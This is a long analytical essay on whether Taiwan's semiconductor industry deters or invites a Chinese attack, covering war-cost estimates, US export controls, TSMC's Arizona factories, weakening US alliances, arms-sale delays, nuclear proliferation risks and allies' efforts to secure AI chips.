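Christopher McCallion of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (2022) that a shortage of chips will not stop Beijing if it is willing to accept a war with the United States. If Beijing does care about the shortage, he argues, it will probably wait until it can make its own chips. This is persuasive if Beijing has already decided to fight, but an undecided government might still put off an attack because of the chips, and a delay of some years would be worth a lot to Taiwan.

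American reliance on Taiwan's chips may do less to deter an attack than it seems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* concludes that this reliance gives Washington a major stake in peace but does not make war less likely. A war to save the factories could easily destroy them. President Trump has not said whether he would defend the island, and he sometimes complains that Taiwan "stole our chip business", according to Axios' *Taiwan 2027* (2025). A president with that view might rather move the factories than defend them. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, suggested that America should abandon Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips.

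### What a war would cost the world

Chips account for only part of the economic damage that might deter Beijing. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output. It expected the Chinese economy to shrink by almost 17% in the first year and the American economy by almost 7%. It put the cost of a blockade without a wider war at about 5% of the world's annual output.

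Older estimates vary because they cover different events. McCallion cites a 2021 industry study that found that if Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped work for a year, they would lose $42 billion in revenue and the world's electronics companies would lose $490 billion. The study also found that the factories would cost $350 billion and take at least three years to replace. He also cites a figure of $2.6 trillion for a conflict in which the United States stayed out but imposed sanctions like those on Russia. A 2016 RAND study estimated that a year of severe war would shrink the American economy by 5 to 10% and the Chinese economy by 25 to 35%.

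The $490 billion figure is almost certainly too low today, because the study came out before the AI boom. All of these estimates are rough, since no modern economy has lost a supplier this important. But both RAND and Bloomberg estimate that China would lose much more than the United States, so Beijing would have a strong economic reason to avoid war even if Taiwan made no chips.

### The motive to deny America the chips

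Export controls may have made Taiwan's chip industry a reason to attack the island instead of a deterrent. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, start from the belief, common in Washington, that whoever leads in AI could gain a decisive advantage. The American lead depends largely on chips that Taiwan makes and that China cannot legally buy, so stopping the factories would slow American AI more than Chinese AI. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to take a permanent lead, a preventive war against its supplier might let them catch up and take the island at the same time.

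China's motive to cut off Taiwan's chips would be strongest in the next few years. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Once it does, cutting off Taiwan will achieve less, so China could conclude that it has limited time to act. The same years include a Communist Party congress in late 2027 and presidential elections in Taiwan and the United States in 2028.

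Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain Beijing's main consideration, and they think Xi has reasons to wait. For instance, he may believe that Americans exaggerate how close AGI is.

Roy is more sceptical and thinks China would not risk such a war over "an economic or technological issue". But his examples show that Beijing accepts serious losses when it believes the Party's hold on power is at stake. Chinese leaders would see AI as a threat to that hold if they expected an American superintelligence to be able to overthrow them. Much of the risk of an attack therefore depends on whether they come to believe that AI could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, and there is little public evidence that they do.

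China also has ways short of war to interfere with the chip supply. Chipmakers need gallium and germanium, which come almost entirely from Chinese companies. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Taiwan's exports to the United States still rose by 73% in 2025, so the pressure has not achieved much yet. But Beijing could try a tighter embargo on minerals long before going to war.

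### Taiwan in the *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to imagine Chinese leaders facing this choice. It is a fictional month-by-month account of how a race to superintelligence might go, and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, the leading American company is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

In the scenario, Chinese leaders fully commit to the AI race in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Some Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips. The leadership instead has spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

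In one scenario, by August 2027 China has 10% of the world's computing power and American companies have 70%. China's AI is two months behind, and its leaders expect the gap to grow. Hawks urge action against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, while doves want to try stealing another model. China also wants an arms control treaty, but the US government isn't interested. In the ending where the race continues, China never attacks. Its leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the Americans refuse because they are winning.

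*AI 2027* concludes in its summary that a race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". The scenario makes the denial motive easy to understand, but it never explains why the hawks lose the argument. It is also already wrong that China would begin to nationalise AI research by mid-2026, since the Chinese government has shown no public sign of doing so.

War could also come before advanced AI, for reasons unrelated to AI. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes this point and notes that AI forecasts usually omit the possibility. The loss of Taiwan's chips would then be a side effect of the war, and it would slow AI development everywhere.

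### Capturing the factories or just stopping them

Conquering Taiwan would probably not be enough for China to use TSMC's factories. McCallion explains that the factories rely on machines from ASML and from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, which could stop supplying them. He cites an industry report that found at least 50 points in the supply chain where one region dominates, most of them in the United States or allied countries. An uncontrolled shutdown would damage equipment that takes months or years to repair, and many engineers might flee or refuse to work. Without new machines, even an undamaged factory would soon fall behind its competitors.

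China might avoid some of these problems by taking over TSMC without a war. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) imagine months of Chinese live-fire exercises that frighten off shipping and cut TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer about $153 billion for 51% of the company, and Beijing promises to protect Taiwan's trade if the sale goes through. The factories would still be running, and foreign suppliers might be reluctant to cut them off.

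Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely. Taiwan's government could block such a sale if it held a "golden share" with a veto over takeovers, and American authorities could try to void a purchase made under military pressure. Workers who resented their new owners could also ruin production by being less careful.

China would not need machines, materials or willing engineers to deny the chips to the United States. It could bomb the factories, cut their power, or keep ships and aircraft from reaching Taiwan. In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, warned that an invasion would make the factories "not operable". That is a good reason not to invade for the chips, but an invasion would also deprive the United States of them.

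Taiwan or the United States might destroy TSMC's factories themselves. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, said in 2023 that the United States should do so if China took Taiwan. *Report evaluating Taiwan's tactics*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether Taiwan should destroy or sabotage the factories, or evacuate its key engineers. Such threats could discourage China from attacking if it wanted to use the factories, but not if it only wanted to stop America from using them.

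McCallion published his paper on 5 October 2022, two days before Washington announced broad controls on chip sales to China. At that time, China still had much more to lose if Taiwan's chip factories stopped.

### Would a war reverse the American lead?

A war might benefit China by narrowing the US lead in computing power. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and doubles them every year, while China has 10 and adds 5 a year. After three years of peace, the United States has 800 and China has 25, a ratio of 32 to 1. If a war limits the United States to adding 10 units a year, it has 130 after three years to China's 25, a ratio of about 5 to 1.

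War narrows the US lead over China but doesn't reverse it. China has 25 units with or without a war, so the war doesn't improve its AI. China does gain time, because the United States needs three years to reach a level it would have reached in less than five months of peace.

The result depends on assumptions that real figures could change:

| Change to the wartime example | US after three years | China after three years | Ratio |
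|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 25 | 5.2 to 1 |
| The US adds 50 a year from factories outside Taiwan | 250 | 25 | 10 to 1 |
| China starts with 20 | 130 | 35 | 3.7 to 1 |
| China's additions double each year, from 5 to 10 to 20 | 130 | 45 | 2.9 to 1 |
| China loses foreign chips and parts, and adds only 2 a year | 130 | 16 | 8.1 to 1 |

The example probably overstates America's starting lead, since the shares that Pilz and colleagues found imply a ratio of about 5 to 1.

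Growth in Chinese production matters more over time. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output roughly doubles every year until 2030. If China's additions kept doubling while US additions stayed at 10 units a year, China would overtake the United States in the fifth year of the war.

For that to happen, Chinese chipmaking would have to flourish during a war while America failed to replace Taiwan's chip production for five years, and neither is safe to assume. Huawei is still short of good memory chips, and Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips that TSMC makes. According to the online essay, Washington would end chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling if war broke out. The essay cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a much more pessimistic one in which world production collapses for perhaps 15 years. The most useful figure would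 be the number of AI chips the United States could get from factories outside Taiwan.

### Moving production to Arizona

So far that figure is small. TSMC opened its first advanced factory in Arizona in late 2024. By May 2026 it was still the only one of six planned factories in operation, according to the Stimson Center, though reportedly few of its chips were faulty. In 2025 TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion there. That year Powers-Riggs and Bresnick pointed out that chips from Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Until that changes, a blockade of Taiwan would also hold up chips made in America.

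The United States and Taiwan agreed on tariff and investment deals in January 2026. Washington would cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 32% to 15% and let chipmakers that invest in America import some chips at low or zero tariffs. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. Taiwan would also buy $44.4 billion of American gas and oil by 2029.

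In February the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose tariffs under the emergency law he had used for the 32% tariff. The ruling removed part of Taiwan's reason for agreeing to the deal. The Congressional Research Service reports that Taiwanese officials still want to keep the deal because the US could impose other tariffs, but that Taiwan's legislature had not approved it by 19 November.

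The US and Taiwanese governments disagree about how much chip production should move to America. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Taiwan should shift half of its chipmaking capacity there, and Taiwan's vice-premier rejected the idea within days. The Trump administration now wants American factories to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. In February 2026 Taiwan said that moving 40% of its chip capacity was "impossible", according to a Reuters report cited by the Stimson Center. These targets differ because Taiwan also makes chips for the rest of the world, so America could meet 40% of its own demand while Taiwan kept well over 60% of its capacity.

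Many Taiwanese fear that the move will weaken their protection. Politicians from the opposition Kuomintang have joked that TSMC will become "USMC", and former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling the company as a "protection fee". The Stimson Center, however, argues that joint investment in AI could give the United States a larger stake in Taiwan's security, especially because American companies need chips now and factories in Arizona cannot supply most of them for years. It admits that Washington's forceful approach has damaged Taiwanese trust.

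The Arizona factories affect the parts of the shield differently, though both sides tend to treat it as one thing. They give the United States less reason to fight for Taiwan's chips and China less reason to destroy them. In the example above, the United States adds 100 units in its first year of peace. If domestic factories could supply 40 of those, and kept doing so each year of a war, the ratio after three years would be almost 9 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, and China's relative position would have improved little. China's need for Taiwan's ordinary chips would hardly change, because the Arizona factories make advanced ones.

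If the United States would defend Taiwan mainly for its location and its democracy, as Turpin urges, moving chip production abroad makes the island safer in the long run. If Trump values Taiwan mainly for its chips, though, the island could lose more from weaker American support than it gains from Chinese restraint. Either way, the years before 2030 look most dangerous, because Washington will have made clear that it wants to stop depending on Taiwan while an attack could still cut off most of the US supply of AI chips.

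## How far US alliances have weakened and what withdrawal would bring

Taiwan's safety in those years depends heavily on American promises, and since 2025 the United States has given its allies more reason to doubt them. US officials speak more harshly about allies, and President Trump has delayed arms for Taiwan. But all the treaties remain in force, the United States still trains and bases forces across Asia, and Congress has made some withdrawals harder. The clearest losses so far are in American missile stocks and in foreign opinion of the United States.

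### What Washington says

The Trump administration's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (White House, 2025) calls deterring a conflict over Taiwan "a priority" and promises a military that can stop aggression anywhere in the first island chain. The strategy says Taiwan matters partly for its chips but "mostly" for its location, so moving chip production to Arizona would not by itself remove the official reason for protecting the island. Taipei Times (2025) reported that President Lai publicly welcomed the strategy.

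Some of the Trump administration's wording on Taiwan is weaker than Joe Biden's. The administration "does not support" unilateral changes to the status quo in the Taiwan Strait, whereas Biden's 2022 strategy opposed them. It also sets "a high bar" for American intervention abroad. Trump has declined to say whether he would defend Taiwan, telling reporters in 2025 "I never comment on that", according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China as a "near-peer"*. Biden had said several times that he would, though his officials insisted each time that the policy had not changed.

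The Pentagon's *2026 National Defense Strategy* followed in January 2026. It promises to deter China "through strength, not confrontation" and never names Taiwan. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* calls the omission surprising but concludes that the US still strongly supports the island. CSIS also cites classified guidance from March 2025, under which the Pentagon reportedly measures its forces against only one scenario, a Chinese attempt to seize Taiwan quickly.

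The change is greater for other allies. The Pentagon treated alliances as the "center of gravity" in its 2022 strategy, according to the United States Studies Centre. It now expects Europeans to take primary responsibility for their own conventional defence, including support for Ukraine. New Geopolitics' *U.S. 2026 National Defense Strategy* notes that South Korea is also to take the lead on the Korean peninsula, with "critical but more limited" American help.

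The Stimson Center objects that the United States is keeping the capabilities that let allies avoid doing more. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites a related complaint, that the Pentagon has not said what will happen to allies that spend too little. If these critics are right, allies have so far lost more reassurance than protection.

### What Washington has done

The most serious quarrel was inside NATO. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. He withdrew the threat within days, but Europeans trusted the alliance less after seeing an American president use economic pressure to try to take an ally's territory. NATO members were already spending more, having agreed in June 2025 to raise spending on defence and related needs to 5% of GDP by 2035.

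Much of the routine military cooperation between the United States and its partners in Asia has continued. In mid-2025, more than 35,000 troops from 19 countries took part in Talisman Sabre, an exercise led by Australia and the United States. The US Army has kept a launcher for long-range missiles in the Philippines since 2024, and the Marines brought anti-ship missiles there in 2025. AmCham Taiwan's *The New Context of U.S.-Taiwan Security Cooperation* (2026) describes US cooperation with Taiwan as now going well beyond arms sales to include coordination between defence industries.

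Congress has also tried to limit a withdrawal. It can slow the removal of troops, although it can't make a president go to war. The defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 restricts cuts below 28,500 troops in South Korea and 76,000 in Europe, but the administration can cut further if it certifies that doing so serves US interests. The same month, Trump signed the Taiwan Assurance Implementation Act, which requires a new review of the State Department's rules on dealing with Taiwan, according to DefenseScoop. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said Taiwan would never be a "bargaining chip". Five months later, Trump called the island's arms package a "negotiating chip".

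### Arms for Taiwan

The United States has approved far more weapons for Taiwan than it has delivered. By August 2026 the undelivered arms were worth nearly $30 billion, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews, summarizing the US-China commission's November report. Much of this problem predates Trump's second term, and the Washington Times' *The long shadow of delay* (2026) describes excessive delays going back decades. Taiwan ordered 66 F-16 fighters in 2019, but in late September 2026 the first two had only reached Hawaii, according to Mint's *Taiwan's US arms pipeline is slowing*. Lockheed Martin had moved its production line from Texas to South Carolina, and the pandemic had disrupted supplies of parts.

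Trump has not yet approved the $14 billion package that he put on hold in May. It would include hundreds of Patriot interceptors, nine batteries of shorter-range air defences, and a command system to connect them. Lawmakers agreed to the sale in January 2026, but it can't proceed until Trump formally submits it to Congress (AP, *Taiwan's government says US hasn't notified it of any pause*, 2026).

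The administration has offered two explanations for not yet approving the $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan. The acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, told senators in May that it had paused some foreign sales to keep enough munitions for the war with Iran. Trump had just described the sale as leverage over China. A munitions shortage would explain late deliveries better than a late approval, because Taiwan usually receives weapons years after Washington approves them. Signing the deal would have taken few missiles, if any, from American forces in 2026. UA.News' *Trump has yet to approve $14 billion Taiwan arms sale* suggests another motive, the fear that a record sale could endanger the trade truce with China. It also quotes an official who thought the administration had become much more likely to split the package into smaller sales.

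Trump and Xi met three times while the package was pending. Their meetings in Beijing in May and Washington in September produced a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs and extended the trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The US ambassador to China said that in Washington Trump asked Xi whether Xi himself would like to buy American weapons.

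There is no public evidence that Trump gave up anything on Taiwan in return. He said in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence, according to a Xinhua report repeated in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). American governments have used that wording since the 1990s, and Beijing has long wanted them to say they "oppose" independence. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute thought the two leaders had probably reached no agreement on the island. He called the decision on arms sales to Taiwan "probably the most important issue to watch", according to Fakti.bg's *Expert*, and expected it no earlier than mid-December. UDN's *140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定* reported that Trump said on 4 December only that he would make a decision.

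UDN also reports that a House committee has approved the Taiwan PLUS Act, which would give Congress only 15 days to review arms sales to Taiwan, the same as for NATO members and Japan. The Senate unanimously passed a similar bill in December 2025, according to FAPA (2026), a group that lobbies for Taiwan. Neither bill would free the $14 billion package, because Congress can't begin its formal review until Trump submits the sale.

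### Missiles and ships

Even a president determined to defend Taiwan would be limited to the weapons available. During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, US forces fired 100 to 150 interceptors from THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles. CNN reported that this was about a quarter of the US stock. In 2026 the United States fought a larger war with Iran before it could replace those interceptors.

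New production will take years to make up the difference. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of the most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025. In January 2026 it agreed with the Pentagon to raise capacity to 2,000 a year over seven years. At the 2025 rate, an order of 300 for Taiwan would use nearly half of one year's output, and US forces, Ukraine and the Gulf states all want the same missile.

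The United States has also sent ships and launchers to other regions. In 2025 it moved Patriot batteries from South Korea to the Middle East for several months. By December it had about a dozen warships in the Caribbean, where it normally keeps one or two. CSIS calculates that this force made up about 38% of the navy's strength at sea. The warships could sail to the Pacific within weeks, but the Pentagon can't replace interceptors that quickly. The missile shortage therefore matters more than the ships' location if Beijing is looking for a period of American weakness.

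### Pressure on Japan

Beijing has meanwhile put pressure on Japan. After Prime Minister Takaichi said in November 2025 that an invasion of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the Chinese government told its citizens not to travel to Japan. It later restricted exports of rare earths to Japan and exports of goods with military uses to Japanese defence companies. According to Jiji Press, the US-China commission's 2026 report lists these measures, along with the detention of Japanese companies' employees. Chinese fishing boats also gathered in large formations in the East China Sea, and in July 2026 China sent patrol ships to waters east of Taiwan. The commission thinks China wanted to challenge Japan's jurisdiction there.

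American support for Japan was uneven. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had advised Takaichi in a phone call not to provoke Beijing over Taiwan, though her government disputed this. But in December 2025, two American B-52 bombers flew with Japanese fighters over the Sea of Japan.

Takaichi did not retract her remark, and her government reached its goal of spending 2% of GDP on defence two years early. So far, Chinese pressure has led Japan to arm itself further. But about 55,000 American troops are based in Japan, so its resistance to that pressure is weak evidence of how it would behave without US support.

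### What people in allied countries believe

In an Asahi Shimbun poll published in April 2025, 77% of Japanese respondents doubted that the United States would protect Japan in a crisis, and 15% thought it would. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 70% to 55% in Japan and from 77% to 61% in South Korea, according to the Pew Research Center. The Pew question was about the United States in general, and people can dislike an ally while still expecting it to help. All these polls were taken before Trump delayed arms for Taiwan.

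In Taiwan, confidence in US protection fell most sharply before Trump returned to office. In October 2021, the Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation found that 65% of respondents thought the United States would send troops if China attacked. By March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, only 34.5% thought so. Many Taiwanese seem to have seen Ukraine's situation as similar to their own, even though the United States had never promised to fight for Ukraine.

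Unification remains unpopular in Taiwan despite doubt about the United States. The commission cites polling in which only 4% of Taiwanese supported it, though 30% expected it to happen eventually. Some people may come to accept an outcome they don't want if they see no way to prevent it.

### Abandoning Taiwan alone

The smallest US withdrawal would be to keep every treaty but let China take Taiwan. Collins and Erickson expect that allies would then doubt US guarantees to defend them. Research on credibility only partly supports this expectation.

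In his 2005 book *Calculating Credibility*, the political scientist Daryl Press used records of what leaders said in private to study how they judged their opponents' threats in several crises. Between 1958 and 1961, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the West to leave Berlin and let them pass. American and British officials still took his threats more seriously over time, because Soviet military power was growing. Press concludes that leaders look at an opponent's current strength and interests and pay little attention to past bluffs.

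In a 2015 statistical study of international disputes, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo instead found that countries that had backed down in one dispute were more likely to face a challenge later. The study covers many more cases than Press's, but a country may back down because it is weak, and weakness also invites challenges. The researchers tried to allow for this, but weakness is hard to measure fully.

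Both studies are mainly about adversaries, but Iain Henry used government archives to examine allies in a 2020 article on the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. He found that several American allies did not want the United States to show unconditional loyalty to Taiwan, because they feared it would drag them into a war over small islands near the Chinese coast. They wanted the United States to protect the allies' interests, which sometimes meant restraint towards Taiwan.

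Henry's finding, the most relevant to Kavanagh's plan, suggests that the United States could abandon Taiwan without losing Japan. But Japan's interests have changed since 1955. China now has a powerful navy, and Takaichi has linked Taiwan's survival to Japan's. The United States would have to show the Japanese that they were safer than before, which would be difficult while moving American troops off Okinawa.

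Some countries would probably accommodate China, at least for a time. President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines tried this in 2016, when he announced a "separation" from the United States while visiting Beijing. In 2020 he gave notice that he would end the agreement that lets American troops operate in his country. China kept pressing its claims at sea, and Duterte restored the agreement in 2021. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., gave US forces access to more bases. The Philippines could reverse course because the US alliance was still available, which might not be the case after a US withdrawal.

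Other allies would be more likely to arm themselves and work together, as some already do. An agreement that lets Japanese and Philippine troops train in each other's countries took effect in September 2025. Australia has chosen a Japanese design for its new frigates. These arrangements would be useful in a war, but neither commits any country to fight for another.

### Leaving Asia

If the United States also ended its treaties in Asia and brought its troops home, its allies would lose the protection of American nuclear weapons. China has more than 600 warheads, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, while Japan, South Korea and Australia have none.

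South Korea reacted to a much smaller US withdrawal by trying to build nuclear weapons. In 1969 President Richard Nixon told Asian allies to provide most of the manpower for their own defence, and in 1971 he withdrew one of the two American divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 troops. President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States found out and threatened to cut off help with nuclear power and to reconsider the alliance. Park cancelled the French deal in 1976.

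Taiwan's government started planning for a nuclear weapon after China tested its first bomb in 1964, when American forces were still on the island. Their departure in the 1970s gave Taiwan another reason to continue but can't have been the original cause. American pressure stopped much of the work in the late 1970s, but Taiwan secretly resumed some of it. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist in the programme and a CIA informant, fled to the United States with evidence, and Washington forced Taiwan to end the project.

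In both cases, the United States stopped the programme by using its partner's dependence on American protection and nuclear supplies. It threatened, for example, to reconsider its alliance with South Korea. If it withdrew, it could no longer make such a threat and would lose much of that influence.

A broader 2014 study by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber also found that, since 1945, countries with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. But guarantees don't always prevent proliferation. Britain and France both built nuclear weapons while they were members of NATO.

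Japan and South Korea could move toward nuclear weapons faster today than South Korea could in the 1970s. Japan keeps about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for about 1,000 bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure of 8 kilograms per bomb. The plutonium comes from civilian reactors and is not ideal for weapons. Japan would also still need to design warheads and build a force that could survive an attack. South Korea has no comparable stock, but it already has submarines that can launch ballistic missiles.

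South Korea and Japan differ more in public opinion. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, 76% of South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons. Support was already at 71% in a late 2021 poll, so Trump's return explains little of it. Most Japanese have long opposed nuclear weapons, which were used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. South Korea would therefore probably build nuclear weapons first, which might then change opinion in Japan.

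The most dangerous period would be between the American withdrawal and an ally's first working nuclear arsenal. China or North Korea might attack to stop the ally from building one, for the same reasons a state might attack a rival's AI programme. Better AI could lengthen this period by making a secret nuclear programme easier to find. The United States could reduce the risk by keeping its guarantee until the new arsenals were ready, but it would then be helping its allies build weapons it has spent 50 years trying to keep them from getting.

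### Leaving every alliance

A complete withdrawal would include NATO. The White House puts the combined economy of America's treaty allies and partners at about $35 trillion. China's is roughly $19 trillion, so they could outspend it if they acted together. But European countries would have to deal with Russia first, and few would have ships or missiles to spare for Asia. Europe would at least have some nuclear protection of its own, since Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces.

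Past retrenchments have gone better than critics of the policy expect. In *Graceful Decline?*, a 2011 study, Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the economic rankings. As many as 15 of these countries retrenched, and six of the 15 later recovered their position, while none of the other three did. Britain, for instance, retrenched by allying with Japan in 1902, which let it bring warships home from Asia to face Germany.

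These numbers are too small to prove much. Even if the six recoveries had been spread at random among the 18 countries, there would have been a 27% chance that none of the three that didn't retrench recovered. Britain also had a capable partner to take over some of its work in Asia, while the United States would be handing its role to countries that are each much weaker than China. MacDonald and Parent's cases are better evidence for reducing some commitments than for ending all of them at once.

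In 2016 Daniel Egel and colleagues at RAND estimated that halving American security commitments could reduce US trade by as much as $577 billion a year and GDP by $490 billion, while saving at most $126 billion in defence spending. They based this on how US trade varied with treaties and troop deployments, after allowing for other influences such as distance and the size of each economy. Kavanagh, a co-author, now wants the United States to stop defending Taiwan but keep its treaties.

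The estimate probably exaggerates the cost, because the United States tends to make alliances with countries it already trades with. Japanese companies, for example, would keep buying American gas if a US base closed. But the study didn't measure the trade that the United States could lose if allies joined China's economic sphere in return for being left alone. Even if the loss of GDP were only a quarter of the estimate, it would roughly cancel out the savings.

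### Why export controls need allies

AI gives the United States a reason to keep its alliances that it did not have in 1971, because American export controls keep advanced chips from China only if several other countries cooperate.

| Place | Main contribution | What China could gain if it stopped cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing the finest circuits | The tools SMIC most needs to make better chips |
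| Japan | Machines that coat and develop wafers; most of the light-sensitive chemicals for printing circuits | Equipment and materials for a domestic supply chain |
| South Korea | Most of the world's high-bandwidth memory | Relief from Huawei's tightest shortage |
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories and advanced packaging | Finished AI chips |

The United States has already found that it can't keep chipmaking equipment from China without its allies. It restricted sales of American tools in October 2022, but Japan's matching rules took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies bought as much foreign equipment as they could both before and after those rules took effect. In the first half of 2024, China accounted for about half of the Dutch company ASML's machine sales, mostly older models that the rules still allowed, so an ally that gave up this business for the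 sake of American policy would lose substantial revenue.

The United States could try to force its former allies to comply with its export rules, under which it claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology. ASML's most advanced machines, for example, use light sources built in San Diego. But this pressure works better on a country that wants American protection. The Netherlands or South Korea could respond by buying fewer American parts, and the United States would also need Dutch tools and South Korean memory for its own chips.

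China can also put pressure on US allies. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in Chinese factories, and carmakers warned they might have to stop production. In November the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control. The Netherlands backed down over cheap car chips while it was still in NATO. Without American support, it would find it harder to keep refusing to sell China the world's best chipmaking machines.

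If the US withdrew, the future of export controls on chips would depend on whether each ally chose to accommodate China or resist it. A Japan that was rearming against China would have its own reasons not to help the PLA get better chips, whatever Washington wanted. South Korea worries more about North Korea and sells a great deal to China, so it would be more likely to trade memory chips for good relations. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the tightest limit on Huawei. Losing South Korea's cooperation could therefore do more harm within a year or two than losing that of the Netherlands, because it takes years to get factories working with Dutch machines.

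### How allies are securing their own AI

Allies also depend on the United States for AI, and some are trying to depend on it less. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have given only 18 allies and partners nearly unlimited access to American AI chips. The list left out Poland, a NATO member that spends a larger share of GDP on defence than the United States does.

South Korea has made one of the largest purchases. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply the country's government and companies with more than 260,000 chips. If these are as powerful as the average Nvidia chip in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, they have as much computing power as about one million H100s. That is slightly more than all the AI chips Huawei was expected to make that year, though South Korea will receive its chips over several years. The government is also paying Korean companies to develop their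 own large models.

Japan is trying to make advanced chips itself. It has promised more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) in support for chips and AI by 2030. Part of this goes to Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce chips close to TSMC's best in 2027. Rapidus made its first test transistors in 2025, but it has never manufactured chips in quantity, which TSMC took decades to learn to do reliably. The European Union plans up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

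Except for Rapidus, these projects give allies more computing power without making them much more independent. They run mainly on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. If the United States withdrew, an ally could keep using the chips it already had, but it would need American permission to buy more. If a war had stopped Taiwan's factories, it could not get more at all.

The United States has tried to bind allies more closely to its own supply chain. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an agreement with Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and others to cooperate on AI, chips and minerals. Members gain a safer supply of technology, and the United States gains partners for its controls without making any new defence commitments.

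This arrangement could keep allies working with Washington after a partial withdrawal, because they would still want American chips and models. But if AI shifts power as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, the arrangement would be a poor substitute for a security guarantee, since an ally abandoned in 2027 could not build a chip industry or a nuclear force before the balance of power changed. If the shift takes decades, as Ding and Narayanan think, Japan and South Korea would have time to build both, and the United States would have less influence over how they used them.
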